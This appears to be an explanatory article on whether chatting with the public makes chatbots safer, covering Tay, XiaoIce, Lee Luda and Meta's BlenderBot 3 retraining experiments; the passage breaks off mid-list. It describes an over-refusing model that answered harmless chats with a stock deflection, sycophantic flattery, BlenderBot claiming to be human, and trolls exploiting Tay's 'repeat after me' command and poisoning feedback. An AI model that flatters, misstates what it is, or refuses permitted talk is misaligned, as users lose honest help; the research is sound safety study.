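# Does Talking with the Public Make a Chatbot Safer?

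## What the claim says and how a conversation can change a chatbot

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Most chatbots today run on a language model, a system that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word and writes its replies one word at a time. Developers normally test a new chatbot internally and then deploy it, making it available to real users. Several developers have claimed that conversations with these users make the chatbot safer.

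Meta stated the claim plainly in August 2022, when it opened BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot, to adults in the United States. In the announcement, Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), the company wrote that initial experiments already showed that the more people interact with the model, the more it learns and "the better and safer it becomes over time — though safety remains an open problem".

Six years earlier, Microsoft had advertised Tay, a Twitter chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, with the line "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Snopes (2016) copied the slogan from Tay's official site, which also promised a more personalised experience. Microsoft promised nothing about safety, and it shut Tay down the day after the launch (Public Radio Tulsa, 2016). In a statement that Fortune (2016) reprinted, Microsoft attributed Tay's offensive posts to the learning that the slogan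 had advertised: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate."

Developers still make the claim, with varying strength. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic asked users of its chatbot Claude to let it train on their chats and gave model safety as one reason. It said the chats would make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations. OpenAI makes a broader claim in its help page *How your data is used to improve model performance*, telling users that sharing their content helps to improve the models' "general capabilities and safety", but not how, or by how much. In an earlier version, which Simon Willison quoted on his weblog in 2023, OpenAI already told users that ChatGPT improves by further training on their conversations. Willison asked what that meant in practice. He had first assumed that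 the company looked for trends in people's questions, or used their ratings, and did not simply feed whatever they typed into the next round of training.

OpenAI also argues more generally that a developer can make each version safer by using what it learned from releasing earlier ones, an approach it calls iterative deployment. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety." In *Our principles*, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), called iterative deployment one of the most important things OpenAI had figured out. He added that it was not the company's only safety strategy, since OpenAI also had to make safe systems and do technical work on alignment.

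### Three readings of the claim

All of these statements link more conversation to a better or safer chatbot, but most of them leave out how one leads to the other. Taken literally, Tay's slogan describes a chatbot that improves by itself as it talks, and Meta's phrase about a model that learns from its experiences can be read the same way. If that reading were correct, the number of conversations would matter a great deal, and nobody at the developer would need to step in. Who was talking would matter just as much, because a system that learns directly from its users learns from the hostile ones too.

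Users' feedback might also make a chatbot safer. People press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, thank the chatbot, or correct it, and the developer trains it to give more of the replies they liked. This improves safety only to the extent that users like safe replies and dislike unsafe ones, and sometimes they don't. For example, a user may be delighted with a reply that endorses a foolish plan. Researchers call it sycophancy when a chatbot agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of truth or the user's own interests.

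Conversations may instead work as fault reports. Users bring situations that the developer didn't think to test, the chatbot handles some of them badly, and staff find and fix the failures. Meta AI also described a plan to train the model out of its mistakes, put it back online and search for more. OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment relies mostly on this explanation. Conversations make a chatbot safer in this way only if the developer acts on the faults they expose, and thousands of pleasant chats about recipes might not expose any.

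The value of an adversarial user, or troll, also differs greatly across the three readings. A troll tries to draw out or teach bad behaviour, or deliberately gives false ratings. This does damage if the chatbot copies its users or learns from their approval. But if a developer is looking for faults, a troll's successful attack may be more useful than a hundred conversations with helpers, the users who converse and give feedback in good faith.

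The "initial experiments" behind Meta's sentence were about training on feedback and filtering out trolls, and most of them did not involve the public. In *BlenderBot 3*, the technical report on the system, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) relied mainly on crowdworkers, whom a developer pays per task to chat with a model or judge its replies. The exception was a study of trolls on the public site. Meta published its claim before it had collected enough conversations from organic users, meaning members of the public who chat for their own reasons, and studied what retraining on them would do.

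### Why the model does not change during a chat

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and the code that uses them. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates training with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". At first the model's predictions of the next word are close to random. Training makes many small adjustments to the weights, over millions of sentences, until the model assigns the highest probabilities to plausible words such as "right" or "around". When a user later types a question, the program uses the weights to compute a reply, normally without changing them.

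A chatbot can still behave differently at the end of a long chat than at the beginning, because each reply depends on the conversation so far. BlenderBot 3 could also store notes about a user, such as "I have a black cat", and look them up later. These changes affect only the text the model reads when talking with that user. They don't change the weights, so the chatbot stays the same for everyone else.

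A conversation can change a chatbot for all its users only if someone trains the model on it. In online learning, the system updates its weights continually while people use it, perhaps after every message. In batch learning, the developer collects conversations over a longer period, selects some and trains on them together. The title of the BlenderBot 3 report describes an agent that "continually" learns, but in a footnote to that word Shuster and colleagues explain that training comes in successive large batches and that "the model is not updated online". A user's correction therefore could not change the model for other users before the next round of training.

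Batch learning helps safety by giving staff time to remove data poisoning (misleading examples or ratings planted in the training data) and to test the new version before release. An online learner changes before anyone can check it. The drawback of batch learning is that a known fault stays in the weights until the next round of training, and until then the developer has to rely on filters around the model.

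### From a conversation to a new version

Developers differ in the details, but the usual cycle runs as follows.

1. The developer releases a version to organic users. Meta made its visitors confirm that they were over 18 and agree not to provoke offensive replies on purpose.
2. The system logs the conversations, apart from those that users hold back. Visitors to BlenderBot 3 could untick a box. Users of ChatGPT can opt out, although OpenAI warns that if they then rate a reply, the whole conversation may go into training anyway.
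3. Staff and automatic tools select from the logs. They take out personal details, and they may discard or give less weight to material from users who look hostile.
4. Somebody labels the selected replies as good or bad. The users may already have done so with the buttons, or the developer may pay crowdworkers to do it.
5. The developer fine-tunes the model on the labelled examples.
6. Staff test the new version against the old one. Shuster and colleagues insisted on this step: a model trained on public conversations must not go out until someone has studied the effect on its safety.
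7. The developer releases the new version and the cycle starts again.

At the logging stage, much depends on the default consent setting. Anthropic used to train only on chats from users who had opted in, but under its 2025 terms it may train on chats from everyone who has not opted out (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). This enlarges the pool of chats and probably makes it more typical of ordinary use. The developer still chooses which chats to train on and how to use them, so even with identical logs, one developer could make its chatbot safer while another makes its chatbot more dangerous.

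User feedback is any sign of what a user thought of a reply, and it can be explicit or implicit. Explicit feedback is a deliberate judgement. For example, users who gave a BlenderBot 3 message a thumbs-down could then pick "Rude / Inappropriate" from a menu. Implicit feedback has to be inferred by the developer, as when a user types "no, I meant Paris in Texas", which shows that the last reply was about the wrong Paris.

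Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. If a chatbot answers insults with insults, its developer might fine-tune it on a few thousand examples of calm replies to insults.

Written examples cannot cover everything people ask, so developers often add a reward model, a second model that learns to predict how people would rate a reply. Its scores then guide the chatbot's training. Given two answers to a question about a kitchen burn, it might score "hold it under cool running water" at 0.9 and "put butter on it" at 0.2, and training would make answers like the first more likely. The scores reflect what the raters preferred, so if they had preferred the butter answer, training would make answers like that more likely instead.

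A safety classifier, by contrast, doesn't change the chatbot's weights. It is a separate model that labels messages safe or unsafe and can block or replace a reply. If the chatbot drafts a slur, for example, the classifier can replace it with a change of subject. BlenderBot 3 launched with a classifier that Meta's researchers had trained on three existing datasets of toxic comments and adversarial dialogue, so this part of the chatbot's safety did not come from its public users. Anthropic's 2025 claim seems to be mainly about this kind of component. A company can make its whole service safer by using chats to improve its detection of scams and abuse, even if the chatbot itself still writes the same replies.

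### What "safer" could mean, and what a fair test needs

In the loosest sense a chatbot becomes safer when it gives fewer harmful replies, but the count depends on who is talking to it. Shuster and colleagues sent test messages to several models with the outside filters removed and recorded how often at least one of three automatic tools flagged the reply as unsafe. On harmless messages the tools flagged 1.1% of replies from the largest BlenderBot 3 model and 2.8% from the original BlenderBot. On messages written to provoke, the order reversed, with 27.8% for the new model and 16.1% for the old one. Which of the two is safer? For a polite user it was the new one, and for a troll the old one. (Neither figure reflects BlenderBot 3's public conversations, which had not yet entered its training.)

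Safety for people in distress has to be judged separately, because a count of toxic words can miss the harm. Someone thinking of suicide may neither write nor receive anything rude, and still come to harm because the reply gently agrees that things are hopeless. BlenderBot 3's standard response to a sensitive topic was to change the subject, which would score well on a toxic-word count but might be wrong for this user. Meta had sensibly written fixed messages for cases where a user mentioned self-harm, but this too was a safeguard that staff added rather than something the chatbot learned by talking.

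Comparing a chatbot with its predecessor rarely shows how talking with the public changed it. Meta AI reported that human judges gave BlenderBot 3 an overall rating 31 percent higher than BlenderBot 2's on conversational tasks. But the new model was also about 58 times as large, and the judges were rating quality rather than safety.

A fair test trains two copies of the same base model, one with the conversation data and one without, and keeps everything else the same, including the other training examples and the filters around the model. Shuster and colleagues report a comparison of this kind for quality. A smaller model called SeeKeR gave good replies 49.3% of the time without feedback training and 59.1% with the best combination of feedback and training method. The design is right, but the feedback came from crowdworkers and a "good" reply was one that helped with the task, so the result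 does not show whether public conversation makes a chatbot safer. An even better test would train a third copy on an equal amount of crowdworker data. If that copy did just as well, the gain would have come from having more examples, not from the public.

A poor choice of judge can ruin an otherwise careful comparison. If a developer trains a chatbot on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and then scores it with a reward model built from the same ratings, the score will very likely rise whether or not the chatbot has become safer, because the training aimed to raise that score. A classifier trained on the same users' complaints has a similar problem. The judge therefore has to be independent of that feedback. For example, the developer could use people who apply a written standard and do not know which copy of the chatbot they are reading. The test messages must not come from the training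 conversations. The developer should also count how often each copy dodges a harmless request, because otherwise a chatbot that refused to discuss anything would get a perfect score.

If the claim is only that public conversations show developers what to repair, developers who use them should be compared with an in-house team that searches for failures with the same time and money, since paid testers might have found many of the same faults before release. Each team repairs the faults it finds, and an independent judge scores the two repaired models. The comparison should also count any harm the public suffered before the faults were repaired.

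## Learning by copying what users say

The simplest way to train a chatbot on public conversations is to treat users' messages as examples of how the chatbot should speak, which doesn't require anyone to rate anything. The developer pairs each user message in the logs with the conversation before it, and trains the model to produce the message from that conversation. If the chatbot writes "I had a terrible day" and a user answers "Oh no, what happened?", the model learns to respond similarly when other people say they had a bad day.

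Developers do this with two kinds of system. A generative model composes its own replies, and training it on the pairs makes it more likely to use wording like the users'. A retrieval model picks a whole reply from a stored collection, so it may send one person's sentence to another person unchanged. Retrieval is easier to control because staff can check the collection beforehand. But if the collection consists of real people's messages, the chatbot can also repeat their private details.

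Both systems treat the user's message as the correct answer, whether it is a kind remark or a slur, so the chatbot gradually comes to write more like its typical users. Copying can therefore make a chatbot safer only if its users behave better than it already does. They must also write the kinds of messages the chatbot is supposed to write. People who talk to an assistant mostly ask questions and give orders, and an assistant that copied them would learn to do the same. Meta later found that adding the human side of BlenderBot 3's public conversations to its training lowered the quality of its replies, and this kind of mismatch may be one reason.

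### Tay

Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search unit launched Tay on 23 March 2016 (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Before the launch, its developers had built its grasp of speech from anonymised public data and material by professional comedians, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*. Microsoft said that Tay would then record its conversations and use them to tailor its speech to particular people, Fortune (2016) reported on the day of the launch. One of the developers told BuzzFeed that the more people talked to Tay, the better it would get at speaking to them in a "more appropriate" way, a remark that Walker (2016) repeated in the magazine Reason. By "appropriate" the developer seems to have meant suited to the person talking, which could well include racist jokes for someone who enjoys them.

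Tay sent more than 96,000 tweets and gained over 50,000 followers during its short public release, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016). AFP's *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot* (2016) reported that the offensive tweets included support for Nazis, sexual comments, and insults aimed at women and Black people. Tay also denied the Holocaust and abused a prominent female game developer, according to Ingram's *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile, Until it Turned into a Racist* (2016). These reports give examples but don't show what share of the 96,000 tweets was offensive. Microsoft deleted the offensive tweets and withdrew Tay, but screenshots kept circulating.

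Microsoft's first statement, on the Thursday, put the posts down to Tay's learning. On the Friday the company's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and gave a narrower explanation. A "coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability in Tay, and Microsoft had prepared for other kinds of abuse but overlooked this one. Lee added that Tay would return only when Microsoft was confident of anticipating malicious intent better, as the BBC's *Tay* reported. (Tay did come back for a short time the following week, by accident, while Microsoft was testing it.)

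These two explanations have different consequences, because learning from hostile users is a risk for every chatbot that copies the public, while a single vulnerability is an ordinary software fault that better testing might have caught.

### Parroting on request

The most likely candidate for the vulnerability is the "repeat after me" command, which made Tay post whatever the user typed next. The Verge searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copied this way, although some of the stranger ones were unprompted. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, has a copy of the article.

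The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) reconstructed the day from tweets and from threads on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Users of the board had been provoking Tay mostly at random since 11:00, but the author thought these first hours of trolling did not corrupt it. At about 16:50 a Twitter user stumbled on the command, and five minutes later instructions were on 4chan. The author first claimed that the planted phrases had entered Tay's language system, so that Tay could reuse them with other people. Later that day he searched for such reuse, found none, and withdrew the claim. He did find one offensive tweet that Tay had not been asked to repeat, which linked the comedian Ricky Gervais with Hitler and atheism. He took it for the sort of muddled sentence a text generator produces from a large body of text. He had no access to Tay's code and said that he might be wrong.

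Parroting on request requires no learning. The program repeats the user's words once, the same user could have posted them directly, and a developer can stop it by removing the command. If the chatbot had learned the phrase, something one user typed on Wednesday morning would turn up in a reply to somebody else that afternoon. Some of Tay's posts clearly go beyond parroting. When asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up, an example New America discusses. But this doesn't prove that users had taught Tay to deny the Holocaust that day, because the public data from before the launch may have contained the same claim.

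Only Microsoft could settle whether Tay learned what it posted from users, by comparing Tay's posts with its earlier training data and its logs. The company never published how Tay worked, and it declined to tell NPR (2016) how it had written the algorithm. Some accounts, such as Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls*, say that Tay used people's replies to refine its way of talking. These accounts match what Microsoft advertised, but they are not independent evidence of what happened inside the system. Tay is therefore weaker evidence about learning from users than its reputation suggests, though it does show that an open invitation to talk can attract people who want to do damage.

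A much smaller case shows the learning more clearly. Exploring Possibility Space quotes a hobbyist whose chatbot turned "casually racist" a day or two after he switched it on. He read the logs and traced the change to one especially hateful person. Out of curiosity he left the chatbot running, and after a few months of conversations with other people it was much less racist, though it still occasionally made racist remarks. This is an anecdote from an online forum, but the developer had the logs that outsiders lacked for Tay.

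### The comparison with XiaoIce

In the post, Lee also mentioned XiaoIce, a similar chatbot that Microsoft had released in China in 2014, as an ethics blog at Santa Clara University noted. XiaoIce had 40 million users by Microsoft's count, and reviewers had praised its conversation. The contrast seems to suggest that Tay's American audience was at fault.

The comparison cannot establish that, because too much else differed. XiaoIce had been running for almost two years, in another language and on other platforms, and China's controls on online speech may have discouraged some of the abuse. Most importantly, XiaoIce's developers chose what it copied. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) explains how, but it describes the system two years after Tay, and XiaoIce may have worked differently in 2016.

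By May 2018 the team had stored more than 30 billion pairs of messages and replies from XiaoIce's conversations with users, and the chatbot took 70% of its replies from its past conversations. These include replies that XiaoIce had given, so the 70% figure does not measure how often it repeated what users had said. Before storing a pair, the system checked whether the reply was empathetic and fitted XiaoIce's character, and it removed pairs with personal details or inappropriate content.

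The team had also been selective about XiaoIce's character. For the version on the Chinese messaging service WeChat, they collected the conversations of millions of people and labelled each person as a desirable model or not, based on whether their conversations contained behaviour such as swearing or bullying. Most of the desirable models were young women, so the team made XiaoIce an 18-year-old girl, "reliable, sympathetic, affectionate".

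XiaoIce shows that a developer can reuse conversations on an enormous scale and still have a popular product, but not that talking made the chatbot safer. Zhou and colleagues tuned it for engagement, which they measured as the average number of turns in a session (23). A long conversation may be a sign of good company or of dependence, and its length doesn't measure how often replies were harmful.

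### A game in which the players are worth copying

The best evidence in favour of copying comes from a free online role-playing game that Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2020) released two years before BlenderBot 3 and described in *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning*. The game is set in the medieval fantasy world of LIGHT, an earlier research project. It gives the player a character, a backstory and a place, and gives the model another character in the same place. They talk for six turns each, and then the player can carry on with a new partner, change characters or stop.

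An automatic "dungeon master" scores each of the player's messages with stars. It ranks the message against thousands of others by how well each fits the character and the conversation so far, and a message in the top 100 earns four stars. The stars count towards badges and a public leaderboard. Players agree to the release of their messages for research and are told in the terms not to share personal information.

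The researchers trained only on the human side of the conversations. They reasoned that an engaged player gives a sensible reply even when the model has just made a mistake, so the player's message can serve as the right answer. When they trained on the model's messages instead, accuracy on conversations from the game fell from about 86% to 74%.

The researchers trained the model three times. The first version learned only from conversations crowdworkers had written for the earlier project, the second also learned from 50,982 messages by players, and the third from another 180,010. By the time the researchers froze the data, 13,188 people had played. They tested each version by giving it conversations from the game and having it pick the player's real next message out of 20. The first version chose correctly 81.6% of the time, the second 84.6% and the third 87.6%.

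Shuster and colleagues also compared players' messages with an equal amount of crowdworker data, a comparison that most studies of public conversation lack. Training on players' messages gave an accuracy of 83.6%, compared with 80.6% for crowdworkers' messages. Some of this advantage comes from the test conversations, which were also from the game, and only from players who had earned at least nine stars. On conversations between crowdworkers, all the added data raised accuracy by just 0.6 points, from 87.1% to 87.7%.

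The players' behaviour also supports this, though less strongly. The game randomly assigned players to different models and recorded how often they went on to another conversation. Training on players' messages raised this rate by 1.3 percentage points, give or take 0.7, from roughly 70%. Two technical changes, one to stop the model repeating itself and one to make its replies less generic, each raised the rate by about twice as much.

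All of these measure dialogue quality or enjoyment. The researchers did not compare how often the models gave unsafe replies before and after learning from players. The learning could not have affected safety much anyway, because a safety classifier checked both sides of the conversation and the live models could only choose from replies the team had vetted for offensive language.

The stars rewarded good acting, not safe conduct as such, and a player in the role of a thief acts well by threatening to rob somebody. Players used "stab" 8.5 times as often as the crowdworkers did and "kills" 4.9 times as often, but they also used "smiles" 12.9 times as often and "hug" 3.7 times as often. Training data that could make a good game character could also make an alarming assistant because, as the researchers point out, "I'm going to steal your money" is far less offensive from a thief in a game than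 from a digital assistant.

The team also tried removing the worst players' conversations, which slightly lowered the model's accuracy. Even clumsy or half-hearted messages had taught it something about how people talk. A developer aiming for safety couldn't assume that abusive messages would be useful too, and might have to accept a slightly less capable chatbot to remove them.

### Lee Luda and the use of private messages

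The South Korean company Scatter Lab built the chatbot Lee Luda, also spelled Iruda, from people's messages to one another. The chatbot had the persona of a 20-year-old student and attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger within a month of its release in late 2020. By early January 2021, users were complaining of vulgar language and of racist, homophobic and ableist remarks, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*.

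Scatter Lab had taken the conversations from two of its own apps, Text At and Science of Love, which collected users' chats on the messaging service KakaoTalk. It trained its algorithms on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 people, without deleting or encrypting names, phone numbers or addresses. Luda selected each reply from 100 million stored messages by women in their twenties, so when it said something affectionate to a stranger, a real woman had probably written those words to somebody she knew.

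The company exposed some of this material itself. From October 2019 to January 2021, it had models and 1,431 KakaoTalk messages on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The messages revealed 22 first names and 34 locations, as well as people's gender and whether they were friends or partners.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission opened an investigation on 12 January 2021. On 28 April it found eight violations of the country's privacy law and imposed penalties of 103.3 million won, about 92,900 US dollars. Scatter Lab had relied on a clause in the apps' terms that mentioned "New Service Development". The commission held that this was not explicit consent, because nobody could have guessed from it that their messages would go into a chatbot. The decision concerned personal data and did not establish which messages, if any, caused the offensive remarks.

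Unlike the trolls who attacked Tay, the people Luda copied were talking to partners and friends, with no idea that a chatbot would reuse their words. People joke, flirt and complain in private in ways that suit the person they are writing to, and the same sentence can be rude or disturbing to a stranger, so keeping trolls out would not have solved the problem.

### Who is talking, and in what role

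The results of copying users depend on who they are, what rules apply, and whether the chatbot should take on their role. The LIGHT players came to play a character, the game rewarded them for playing it well, and the model had the same task. Anyone on Twitter could talk to Tay, and people who got an outrageous answer had an audience for it. A chatbot can also pick up hostile material from conversations without being trained on them, as when xAI's chatbot Grok repeated extremist views from users' posts on X in 2025.

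Filters like those XiaoIce's developers used can offset some of the harm of learning from badly behaved users, but then much of the credit for safety belongs to the people who set the filters. Filters also cannot supply examples of a role that users never played. When someone asks an assistant whether it is safe to stop taking a medicine, the message shows how a worried patient writes, but it doesn't contain the safe answer. A developer who wants the chatbot to learn that answer has to get it from somebody else.

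## BlenderBot 3 before and after training on public conversations

After releasing BlenderBot 3, Meta collected the chatbot's conversations with members of the public and trained a successor, BlenderBot 3x, on them. To determine which replies were right, Meta used people's ratings of the chatbot's replies and safe replies that its own researchers wrote. Comparing the two models is the most direct published test of whether talking with the public makes a chatbot safer. Both models are several years old, so their error rates are a poor guide to current products. The comparison is still useful because Meta's researchers tried several ways of using the same conversations and published the results for each.

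### What Meta had tested at launch

The "initial experiments" in Meta's announcement, which did not include retraining on public conversations, came from two companion studies.

For *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, the study on feedback, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) asked 152 crowdworkers what they would like a chatbot with internet access to do. The workers proposed 1,108 tasks, such as choosing gravel for a driveway or finding a child-friendly resort in the Bahamas. Crowdworkers then worked through these tasks with several chatbots and marked each reply as satisfactory or not. If a reply was poor, they described the problem and then suggested a better search query, picked a more useful search result, or wrote a better reply.

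The researchers trained new versions on this feedback, had crowdworkers talk to those versions, and trained again on the second batch. The second round improved the replies further, so more conversation did produce a better chatbot in this setting. But the researchers measured the quality of the replies, not their safety, as they did for the SeeKeR model in the same study. Conversations about topics like gravel also give a chatbot few chances to be unsafe.

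The other study, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022), tested ways of discounting hostile feedback from trolls, but it simulated most of the trolls and trained a safety classifier, not a chatbot.

At launch, the claim of "better" therefore had some support from paid testers, but the claim of "safer" had much less. The announcement also presented a training method called Director as part of Meta's approach. Director scores each possible next word for how likely and how acceptable it is, and the chatbot uses words that score well on both. Some of the same researchers had already used it in a separate study to reduce toxic language. However, according to the technical report on BlenderBot 3, the version Meta AI released did not use Director yet.

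### The first days in public

Meta opened the website on Friday 5 August. By Monday morning Jeff Horwitz, a Wall Street Journal reporter, had posted screenshots of the chatbot claiming that Donald Trump was still president and that Jews were "overrepresented among America's super rich" (Hearing, 2022, *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot*). The chatbot also told CNN that it was "alive" and "human" and had an Asian wife (Thorbecke, 2022, *It didn’t take long for Meta’s new chatbot to say something offensive*). Its opinion of Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, ranged from "great and a very smart man" to "too creepy and manipulative", depending on who asked.

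Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, replied on the Monday. She said the offensive replies were painful to see but argued that developers need public demonstrations to build robust chatbots. Meta AI had already collected 70,000 conversations and planned to use them to improve the chatbot. The quarter of participants who gave feedback had flagged 0.11% of 260,000 messages as inappropriate.

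In *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’*, Meyer (2022) compared this with Microsoft's quick withdrawal of Tay. He wrote that, six years later, a company could treat offensive replies as a necessary part of training, and he thought that was fair enough.

BlenderBot 3's weights stayed the same during the demonstration, so visitors had not trained it to make these claims. The replies must have come from its earlier training, from web pages it had searched, or from what the user had just written. That weekend, the public therefore exposed faults the chatbot already had rather than teaching it bad behaviour. Whether it became safer depended on what Meta did about those faults.

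### Who talked to the chatbot, and how it replied

In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed the 227,637 conversations from 5 August to 17 November 2022 that users had agreed to share. These contained about 2.5 million messages from people and 2.8 million from the chatbot.

The researchers ran the safety classifier from the launch on every conversation. They called a conversation "adversarial" if the classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, and "standard" otherwise. This made 60,128 conversations, or 26%, adversarial. The researchers admit that the threshold is fairly arbitrary. The share would have been 42% with a 2% threshold and 47% with a 1% threshold. The rule counts flagged messages anywhere in a conversation, so it doesn't show whether the user set out to cause trouble.

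Crowdworkers then judged about 13,000 messages, deciding each by a majority vote of three. They found 0.59% of the chatbot's replies inappropriate in standard conversations and 2.4% in adversarial ones, compared with 4.8% and 23.0% of the messages people wrote. Imitating these people would have made the chatbot's replies inappropriate much more often.

Over all conversations, the crowdworkers found 1.1% of the chatbot's replies inappropriate. If that rate held for all 2.8 million replies, the chatbot sent about 30,000 inappropriate ones in fifteen weeks, even with its filters on. Users flagged fewer than 3,000 replies as inappropriate, or 0.10%. Crowdworkers reviewed 2,272 flagged replies and rated 45.8% of them good, so many of these flags were doubtful too. Pineau's figure of 0.11% for the first week was based on the same kind of flag, so the true rate of inappropriate replies was probably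 several times higher.

The mix of users also depended on how people found the site. Before the launch, Meta used advertisements to attract a small group of visitors, who were much less adversarial than later users and triggered the classifier less often. After the launch and the press coverage, many people wanted to talk about divisive politics, Facebook and Zuckerberg. A developer that collects public conversations may therefore get different training data from one month to the next.

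### The reward model and its labels

Xu and colleagues needed to know which of the chatbot's millions of replies were worth learning from. Users had rated fewer than one in twenty, so the researchers trained a reward model to sort the rest into good and bad.

The researchers had three sources of labels. Organic users had supplied 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, and crowdworkers had supplied 22,928 judgements on messages from the same public conversations. The researchers could also add older datasets of safe and unsafe messages, which were unrelated to BlenderBot 3's public users.

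When trained only on users' reactions, the reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 80.7% of test messages. Training it only on crowdworkers' labels raised agreement to 88.8%. Adding users' reactions to those labels, after removing reactions from users who seemed unreliable, raised it to 89.2%. In a further experiment that varied the number of paid labels, 1,931 of them gave an accuracy of 82.5%, slightly better than about 80,000 reactions from the public.

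This comparison favours the crowdworkers somewhat, because crowdworkers also labelled the test messages. A reward model that learns from one group will naturally do well at predicting that group. But the paid labels had the same advantage in recognising safety, and there the public's reactions seem to have made things worse. The researchers tested the reward model on an older set of safe and unsafe messages, which different crowdworkers had written for an earlier project:

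| Labels for training the reward model | Accuracy on good and bad replies | Accuracy on safe and unsafe messages |
|---|---|---|
| Users' reactions | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| Crowdworkers' labels | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Crowdworkers' labels and filtered users' reactions | 89.2% | 87.6% |
| Crowdworkers' labels, users' reactions and older safety datasets | 87.5% | 98.2% |

Adding the older datasets produced the best safety result, 98.2%, but that figure is probably too high because one of the datasets came from the same source as the test messages. Even so, most of the reward model's safety performance came from the work of people paid by Meta or other researchers. The public mainly contributed the conversations, which gave the crowdworkers realistic replies to judge.

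### Learning from good and bad replies

Once the reward model had labelled the replies, the researchers trained the chatbot on both kinds. For a good reply they used ordinary training, which raises the probability of each word in the reply. For a bad reply they used a method called the Cringe loss. (A loss is a number that measures how far a model's output is from what the developer wants, and training adjusts the weights to make it smaller.)

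The Cringe loss works word by word. Suppose the chatbot once wrote "You are an idiot". For each word in this reply, the program picks another word that was also likely under the model at that point, perhaps "expert" in place of "idiot". It then adjusts the weights so that "expert" becomes more likely than "idiot" after "You are an". The model learns to avoid the bad reply, but the method doesn't supply a good one, because the alternative is only something the model might have written anyway.

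Xu and colleagues first compared different ways of using the data on a version of BlenderBot 3 with 3 billion parameters, because the full version, with 175 billion, was expensive to train. They used the reward model to estimate what share of the new replies were good. They also calculated an F1 score, which measures how many words the replies had in common with those that members of the research lab had written for the same conversations. A perfect match scores 100.

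| What the researchers added to the small model's training | Reward score | Overlap with expert replies |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.3% | 16.5 |
| Existing dialogue datasets | 82.9% | 16.3 |
| All users' messages | 79.0% | 15.3 |
| All the chatbot's own replies | 84.2% | 16.6 |
| Replies with users' own thumbs up or down | 85.1% | 15.2 |
| Replies with labels from a reward model trained on users' reactions | 89.5% | 16.8 |
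| Replies with labels from the full reward model | 90.4% | 17.5 |
| The same, with a second round on the new model's replies | 94.5% | 17.8 |

Training the chatbot to copy its users made it worse, which is unsurprising given how badly they behaved. Adding all of the chatbot's own replies to the training data helped very little, since that taught it to repeat its mistakes along with its successes. Training directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings raised the reward score slightly but lowered the overlap with expert replies. There were too few ratings, and some were wrong.

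The larger gains came when a reward model extended the labels to every reply. A reward model trained only on users' reactions did nearly as well on the reward score as the full one, which is evidence that ordinary people's ratings can improve a chatbot. The existing dialogue datasets improved neither score, so the gain did not come simply from having more examples. The researchers suspected that those datasets were too different from what the public talked about, but they did not test an equal amount of new crowdworker conversation.

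The reward score is also biased toward showing improvement, because the same reward model chose the training examples. Overlap with expert replies is a more independent measure, and it rose only from 16.5 to 17.8.

### Better replies were not safer replies

The researchers then checked whether the small model had become safer. They took conversations from the public data, had each version of the model write the next reply, and used an updated safety classifier to count the safe replies. They sorted the conversations into four levels. At the lowest, the original classifier had found nothing unsafe in the conversation. At the highest, it had flagged at least 5% of the messages and the reward model had rated the original reply as bad.

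At the highest level, 64.2% of the original model's replies were safe, compared with 59.8% after training with the reward model's labels. At the other three levels, the rate changed by no more than 0.4 points. The training raised the reward score from 83.3% to 90.4% but did not improve safety, and it may have reduced safety in the hardest conversations.

The 4.4-point fall could be due to chance. All the safety scores are multiples of 0.2, which would fit a test of 500 conversations per level, and a difference this large would not be very unusual in a test of that size. But the scores show no improvement, even though the reward model was trained on safety datasets as well as general ratings.

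Xu and colleagues suggest two explanations. The reward model scored replies on many things other than safety, such as whether they were on topic, so a slightly offensive reply could still score well overall. Some unsafe replies probably also ended up among the good examples, and training would then have made similar replies more likely.

Both explanations apply to many chatbots besides BlenderBot 3. Its users mostly complained about replies that made no sense or ignored what they had said, and inappropriate replies were rare. A chatbot trained on general approval learns mostly about the common faults.

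### Teaching the model what to say instead

The researchers then used the updated classifier to find unsafe replies in the public conversations and trained the model to avoid them using the Cringe loss. Safety at the highest level hardly changed, at 64.8%, and the model often produced incoherent text. It had learned what to avoid on sensitive subjects but had too few examples of good replies.

The researchers therefore made examples of safe behaviour for the model to train on. They ended each conversation at the point where the chatbot had written something unsafe, and replaced the unsafe reply with a safe one: "This seems to be a sensitive subject. Can we talk about something else?"

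This made 99.4% of replies safe even at the highest level, but the reward score fell sharply to 39.7%. The model had seen the same sentence about sensitive subjects so often in training that it also used it in harmless conversations, where the reply was safe but useless.

To fix this over-refusal, the researchers made two changes:

- They varied the safe reply. A program picked out a name or topic from the last message and inserted it into one of several templates, so that the chatbot would mention what it did not want to discuss. This tied the refusal more closely to the conversation.
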